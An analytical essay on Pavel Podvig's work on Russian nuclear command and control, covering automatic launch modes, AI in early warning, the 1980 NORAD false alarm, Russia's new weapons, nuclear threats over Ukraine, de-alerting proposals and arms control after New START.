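Podvig is not very troubled by Khalin's automatic mode. By the time it mattered, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command, contact with them would have been lost and the detectors would have registered nuclear explosions. An officer deep inside a mountain would be watching for a red light to show that these conditions had been met. Podvig asks whether it matters if that officer then turns a key or the signal goes straight to the circuit.

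The officer's role may matter more than Podvig allows. An officer could hold back if the pattern of explosions looked strange, much as Soviet leaders might have let a single explosion go unanswered. A machine would hold back only if its programmers had anticipated that case. Podvig's own 2025 paper treated the need for a human assessment as an important feature of the system. But much depends on how free the officer is to decide, and a crew that has trained for years to send the order when the light comes on may add very little judgment of its own.

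Podvig worries more about the start of the process, when computers and officers assess the warning data and the leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. These steps are already partly automated. A mistake here would remove one of the three conditions on the reserve post, leaving only the two that equipment can check. The same would happen if the leaders sent the command early in a crisis, as he presumes they would have done under Belyakov's proposal. Even then, a false retaliation could happen only if the detectors reported explosions that had not happened, or misread real ones, while the leaders were out of contact. That is unlikely, but much less so in a war, when communications fail for many reasons.

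Podvig has been fairly tentative about artificial intelligence. In 2019 he gave a talk, *Nuclear command and control and AI*, at a workshop in New York that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute helped to organise. In November 2023 he wrote on his website that he had not reviewed the literature, and he asked readers to recommend good studies. He suspected that AI might differ from older technology only in degree. Leaders already depend on computer-processed information, and he did not think it necessarily mattered whether AI did some of that processing.

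His example was an American false alarm. On 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The North American air defence command, NORAD, which received data from all the satellites and radars, reported that none of them had detected anything. Eleven minutes after that report, the Pentagon's command centre nevertheless called a conference about the threat, and ten minutes later it raised the conference to a higher level. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

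The cause was a faulty 47-cent computer chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other centres a message with the number of incoming missiles, to show that the circuits were working, and the chip was inserting the digit 2 at random. When the error recurred three days later, the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although by then the operators knew that the system was producing false messages.

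Podvig concluded that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The operators had sensor data showing that there was no attack, but they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists told them what to do when numbers appeared and had no entry for a display that made no sense. He then imagined that the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

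The episode supports a narrower point, though, because people did dismiss the bad display, if slowly, and the alarm never reached the highest level of conference, which would have brought in the president. Podvig places more weight on the assumptions behind a procedure than on the technology. If planners assume that an attack could come at any minute, both their checklists and the operators' own judgement will push operators to react. Petrov started from the opposite assumption in 1983.

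Podvig's historical work suggests two further inferences about AI. The rule of waiting for explosions would protect against a mistaken algorithm as well as it protected against faulty satellite software. His worry about officers who trust their sensors too much would also apply if AI made a warning system more accurate. The system would give fewer false alarms, but people might be less ready to question the ones that remained.

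### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear use. The United States did so formally in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. In Lima on 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* compares this to a joint document that France, Britain and the United States submitted in 2022 during the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

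Russia is not a party to either joint text, but it supports the general idea, according to *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), which found that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty agree on keeping humans in the loop. It is unclear how far they mean the same thing by this. All five also see value in using AI to detect threats early and support decisions.

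Podvig thinks the danger lies there, and a promise about the final decision does not cover it. A government could keep that promise even if its leaders received an algorithm's warning that hundreds of missiles were on the way. Khalin's automatic mode might not break the promise either, because Russia's leaders would have to switch it on and could call that the human decision.

The wording also causes problems inside Russia. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a report published by the European Leadership Network, found that specialists lack a common language for the subject, which complicates discussions among themselves and with other countries. It suggested that the five states could add AI terms to their shared glossary of nuclear terms. "Automated" and "automatic" would be sensible terms to add first.

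## What do new weapons and nuclear threats achieve, and how would Podvig reduce the risk?

Most of the command system Podvig describes is Soviet in origin, but some of the weapons it would launch are new. President Vladimir Putin presented several of them to the Russian parliament on 1 March 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. They included those now known as Sarmat, Avangard, Burevestnik and Poseidon.

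### The new weapons

Sarmat is a heavy, liquid-fuelled, silo-based missile that can carry about ten warheads. It succeeds the R-36M2, the largest Soviet missile, whose remaining examples are decades old. Sarmat flew successfully in April 2022, and in September 2023 the head of the Russian space agency announced that it was on combat duty. A year later, satellite photographs showed a crater where its test silo at Plesetsk had stood. In June 2026 Dmitry Kornev wrote in *Izvestia* that putting Sarmat on combat duty was part of the current renewal of the strategic forces, so the 2023 announcement was probably premature.

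Avangard is a glide vehicle that rides on an intercontinental missile. An ordinary warhead coasts through space on a high arc, while Avangard separates from its rocket, drops into the upper atmosphere and glides from there, turning as it goes. Both travel at well over five times the speed of sound, the usual definition of "hypersonic", so speed is not what sets the glider apart. Its low path matters more, because the curve of the Earth hides it from radar for longer. A radar on the ground can see an object at height *h* out to a distance *d*:

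*d* = √(2*Rh* + *h*²)

Ground radar can see a warhead 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but a glider at 50 kilometres only from about 800. At six kilometres a second, the glider would cover that distance in a little over two minutes. Satellites would still detect the rocket's launch. Russia put its first Avangard gliders on duty in December 2019, and outside estimates put the number at about a dozen.

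Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, which would in principle give it almost unlimited range. Beaudemont writes in *Poseidon, Burevestnik, Sarmat*, an article in a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, that an explosion at the Nyonoksa naval range in August 2019, which American officials linked to the missile, killed five nuclear engineers and two soldiers. In October 2025 the chief of the General Staff reported a flight of 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, roughly the speed of an airliner. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a large warhead to an enemy coast. Putin announced that month that it had run on its reactor for the first time after leaving a submarine. Neither announcement meant that the weapon was in service.

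Podvig traces part of this activity to the 1980s. In a 2017 article on the Soviet response to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from missiles, he used Soviet documents to show that Moscow chose to work on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons rather than race the Americans in that technology. Some of those programmes survived the Soviet Union. In his 2006 article on accidental launch, Podvig attributed the shape of both countries' forces largely to "very strong institutions" left over from the Cold War. He expected these institutions to find new reasons for their programmes if the old reasons disappeared.

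The weapons also have a political use. In January 2026, the newspaper *Kommersant* asked former president Dmitry Medvedev what would follow the last arms control treaty. He pointed to Burevestnik and Poseidon, as quoted in Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026).

Podvig sees much less military use in the new weapons. He has said that Russia did not really need Avangard, because it hardly changes which targets Russian missiles can hit. The numbers support him, at least for now, since the United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles and Russia has roughly 1,500 deployed strategic warheads. His historical work suggests the same about Burevestnik and Poseidon. Soviet planners thought that retaliation would succeed even if only about 15 percent of mobile launchers survived, and a cruise missile arriving half a day later would add little to that.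 Sarmat is easier to justify, since Russia needs some replacement for an ageing missile. The best argument for the others is that they insure against much larger American defences in the future, but that need is much less urgent than Putin suggested.

A weapon with little military value can still be dangerous. In 2019 Podvig, John Borrie and Amy Dowler wrote a study for the United Nations, *Hypersonic Weapons: A Challenge and Opportunity for Strategic Arms Control*, which dealt largely with long-range gliders, including ones with conventional warheads. These gliders can turn, so a country that detects one may not know where it is going. It also may not know whether the warhead is nuclear. The "opportunity" in the title was that few countries had these weapons yet, so governments could still agree on limits.

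Ordinary cruise missiles already cause the second problem. *Lock them Up*, a UNIDIR paper (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), describes how five Russian strategic bombers took off in November 2015 to strike targets in Syria. The bombers carried conventional missiles, but they can also carry nuclear ones.

Sidharth Kaushal takes the new weapons more seriously as a guide to Russian strategy. In *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement*, published in October 2026 by RUSI, a London defence institute, he forecasts a shift towards offence and "early-strike options". He expects Russia to improve silo missiles such as Sarmat, add glide vehicles and invest in ways of disabling satellites, while mobile missiles and submarines become a reserve for retaliation.

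If he is right, this matters for Podvig's account of the launch procedure, because Russia would be relying less on the mobile missiles that made a deep second strike workable, and its leaders would be less able to wait.

But a preference for silos fits several strategies. Kaushal's phrase "prompt response" could describe launch under attack as well as a first strike. Russia is also still replacing older missiles with the mobile Yars, according to Kornev, which seems at odds with a smaller role for mobile launchers. Kaushal's forecast gives good reason to doubt that Russian practice will stay as Podvig describes it, but it isn't evidence that the launch procedure has already changed.

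### Nuclear threats and the war in Ukraine

When Putin began the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered the strategic forces to a higher degree of readiness. The defence minister reported the next day that command posts had put extra staff on duty, a much smaller step than issuing the preliminary command. In *The limits of nuclear threats*, Podvig reads the order as a claim that being a nuclear power gave Russia special rights, and argues that the rest of the world rejected it.

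The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the order. In June 2022 the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". That autumn the leaders of China and India, which had been less critical of the war, spoke publicly against any nuclear use. In November the G20, which includes Russia, declared at its Bali summit that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is "inadmissible".

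According to Podvig, this pressure worked partly because critics could hold Russia to a rule it had already published. Its 2014 military doctrine allows nuclear use in response to a nuclear attack, or to conventional aggression "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". Many American officials believed that the real threshold was lower and that Russia would use a nuclear weapon to end a conventional war on its own terms, a supposed strategy known as "escalate to de-escalate". Under pressure, Russian officials cited the doctrine and denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Some suggested that Western aid threatened Russia's existence. Podvig finds that argument weak because Russia could avoid defeat by stopping the war and withdrawing.

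In the autumn of 2022, as its army was retreating, Russia announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend them "with all available forces and means". Podvig thinks this was an attempt to present the loss of occupied land as a threat to the state itself. It was unconvincing, since even most of Russia's supporters did not recognise the annexation. He believes the leadership saw this weakness too, because it changed the wording of its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The new text permits a nuclear response to a conventional attack that poses a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Podvig doubts that this strengthens the case for defending unrecognised conquests.

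Podvig concludes that the episode showed nuclear weapons to be "essentially unusable" and a poor instrument of coercion. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks. Podvig himself says that no outsider knows for certain whether Russia considered using them in 2022. Bunn (2026) reports in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Putin would use them if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never did, so the restraint Podvig describes was not tested in the situation that worried the agencies most. Russia's nuclear doctrine is also a weak barrier, because Russia can rewrite it in the middle of a war. Podvig notes in his 2025 paper that the new text leaves much uncertain, most likely on purpose.

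In October 2022, Podvig also pointed to practical barriers, saying that Putin would have to cross several lines before giving an order (The Moscow Times, 2022). Western intelligence agencies were reporting no sign that Russia was deploying nuclear weapons, but Podvig warned that they were least likely to detect the most important step, the decision itself.

The strongest disagreement on coercion comes from Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London think tank. In *Russian nuclear intimidation* (2023), he credits Russia with "substantial success" in constraining Western support, and points out that Western leaders explicitly gave the risk of escalation as a reason for holding back military aid. Re: Russia's *The Doctrine of Nuclear Non-Deterrence* (2024) similarly argues that the threats limited both the scope and the quality of the aid.

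Others think the threats achieved less. Blank (2025), in *Vladimir Putin's endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness*, calls them only partly successful, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* reports that Russian leaders are frustrated with the results. That frustration is visible in a public debate in Moscow about whether anyone still believed the threats. In this debate, described by Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield (2024) in *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears*, some experts called for a nuclear strike on Europe to restore fear. Podvig notes that even Sergey Karaganov, the best-known of these advocates, accepted that Russia would have to explain itself to non-Western countries before a strike.

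Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. If Russia aimed to stop Western aid, it failed, and Podvig is right. But Ukraine could lose lives and territory because of slower deliveries and limits on the kinds of weapons supplied, and Giles quotes the leaders themselves to show that fear of escalation played a part in both. A threat can therefore be useful to Russia even if the weapon behind it is almost impossible to use. It probably works best on governments that are unsure whether the weapon can be used.

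Podvig was also much less reassuring in his 2025 paper than in the essay. He wrote that the war "brought in almost every factor that makes accidents more likely". Hostility between Washington and Moscow was the worst since the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Russia, and to some extent the West, seemed willing to use the risk of escalation to manage the conflict. He saw some evidence that this had made everyone more careful, but thought a catastrophic misunderstanding was more likely than it had been for decades.

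The two texts are compatible if "unusable" refers to a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons. International opinion and a published doctrine can make it hard for a leader to justify a nuclear strike planned over several weeks. They give much less protection against a false alarm that leaves ten minutes to decide, especially when the officers on duty no longer think an attack is unlikely. "Unusable" is too strong if it leads readers to forget the danger of a false alarm.

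### Keeping missiles off alert

Podvig's most unusual proposal, in the 2006 article, is to take missiles off alert in secret. He reached it by rejecting the alternatives. In 1994 the United States and Russia had agreed to remove target data from their missiles, but Podvig pointed out that crews could reverse this in minutes if they believed an attack was coming. Some experts suggested that the two countries put sensors beside each other's silos to prove that nothing had been launched, but in a crisis, a sensor that stopped transmitting might look like sabotage.

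Other experts wanted each country to keep only about 500 warheads on alert, hoping that neither could then destroy the other's forces in a first strike. Podvig calculated that fewer Russian missiles would survive such a strike than with the forces of 2005. Russia could avoid this by putting single warheads on its silo missiles or sending more submarines to sea, but its military had already rejected such changes. Russia would have as much reason as before to want the option of launching early.

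Most plans for taking missiles off alert, or "de-alerting", included inspections. Podvig thought the inspections would make a crisis worse, since each side would see the other putting its missiles back on alert and rush to do the same. He also argued that inspections weren't needed to prevent accidental launches, because a missile that cannot fly can't be launched by mistake, whether or not the other side knows it is off alert.

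He therefore proposed that both countries keep their entire forces off alert most of the time and sometimes return the missiles to alert, without revealing when they did either. Neither country would need a treaty or even an announcement. The change would mainly affect land-based missiles, because bombers were no longer on high alert and he counted submarines on patrol as effectively off alert already.

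Podvig argues that taking missiles off alert would not invite a surprise attack, because an attacker could never know when to strike and would have to assume that the missiles were ready. This is reasonable in peacetime, but in a crisis both governments would probably put their missiles back on alert, just when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Secrecy would also prevent each side from being reassured by the other's restraint, and the public could not tell whether anyone had adopted the policy.

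The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, proposed that the United States openly remove rapid-launch options from its war plans, without waiting for Russia, so that its missiles would not go back on alert in a crisis. This would be less risky for the United States than for Russia, because so many US warheads are on submarines that an attacker cannot find, while Russia relies more on land-based missiles.

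### Keeping short-range weapons in storage

No treaty with inspections has ever covered non-strategic weapons, which include short-range missiles, torpedoes and bombs for tactical aircraft. In 2017 Podvig and Serrat estimated that Russia had about 2,000 such warheads and that the United States kept about 180 bombs in five European countries. Neither country normally keeps these warheads on missiles or aircraft, and Podvig and Serrat proposed a binding agreement to keep them separate.

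Russia would keep its warheads at twelve national storage sites, away from the units that would use them. Inspectors would not enter those sites or count the warheads there, which would remove the main obstacle in earlier negotiations. They would visit the smaller storage sites near military bases to confirm they were empty. If they found a suspicious container, the host country would use a radiation detector to show that it held nothing nuclear. Each side could suspend the arrangement in a crisis, but moving warheads out of storage takes time and other countries might notice.

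The plan could begin without negotiations, and a treaty would come later. Each government would declare that it kept its weapons in storage, then invite the other to visit disused sites and try out the inspections. UNIDIR has since tested ways of proving that a site is empty in a field experiment at Menzingen, Switzerland. Podvig edited the report on the experiment and wrote one of its chapters, *Non-Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Podvig, 2023).

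The main objection is that the two sides would give up different things. Russia says its weapons are already in central storage, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) agree that most, if not all, of the warheads are there. The American bombs are in vaults under aircraft shelters at NATO bases, and NATO would have to move them to a separate bunker in Europe or back to the United States. Podvig and Serrat acknowledged that a withdrawal would be controversial within the alliance. NATO would also get no reduction in Russia's much larger stockpile.

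Events since 2017 have weakened the proposal's political assumptions more than its technical side, making agreement harder. SIPRI reports that Russia claims to have deployed nuclear weapons in Belarus and that Polish leaders want to host American ones. If the Belarusian claim is true, an agreement would have to cover a third country's territory and undo a deployment that Russia has advertised.

### After New START

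New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China. Podvig told The Moscow Times (2026) that Washington could have accepted the offer and sought a deal with China at the same time, because "one doesn't necessarily exclude the other."

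Podvig told Russia Matters that Moscow values nuclear arms treaties because they show it to be the equal of the United States and indicate the state of relations between the two countries. He did not think Russia would worry much about whether the American arsenal had 1,550 warheads or 3,550. This fits his view that a fairly small surviving force is enough to deter an attack.

Lavikainen (2026), in *Expiration of New START*, advised treating the offer with suspicion, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that it included no verification. The same article quotes an American government finding that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit slightly during parts of 2024. If Podvig is right that the exact numbers matter little, a small violation would not be dangerous, but the cap itself would also do little for security, and its value would depend on whether it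 led to talks. A year's extension would have run out in February 2027.

### Why technical fixes have limits

Podvig has become more doubtful about technical solutions since 2006, when he wanted measures that did not depend on trust, because trust would take too long to build. In the 2025 paper, he argued that governments can make accidents less likely but cannot rule them out. Warning and command systems are so complex that their parts can fail together in ways nobody predicted, and secrecy makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Nuclear weapons are also politically useful only if other countries believe they might be used, so a government that relies on them has a reason to maintain some risk of their use, and no technical fix can remove that reason.

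Podvig therefore thinks it is more reliable to reduce the hostility between nuclear-armed states and their dependence on these weapons. As a practical step, he suggests that states should face consequences for making nuclear threats. When Russia announced exercises with tactical nuclear weapons in May 2024, he urged governments to "double down on 'nuclear threats are inadmissible'", quoted in Meduza's *Russia's tactical nuke drills are Putin's latest effort to restore fear* (2024).

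Condemnation has not ended the threats. In October 2026, Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* still described them as a way to "bully and coerce". The larger difficulty is that hostility is hardest to reduce when the danger is greatest. A government at odds with Russia cannot end that hostility by itself, but it could take its own missiles off alert.
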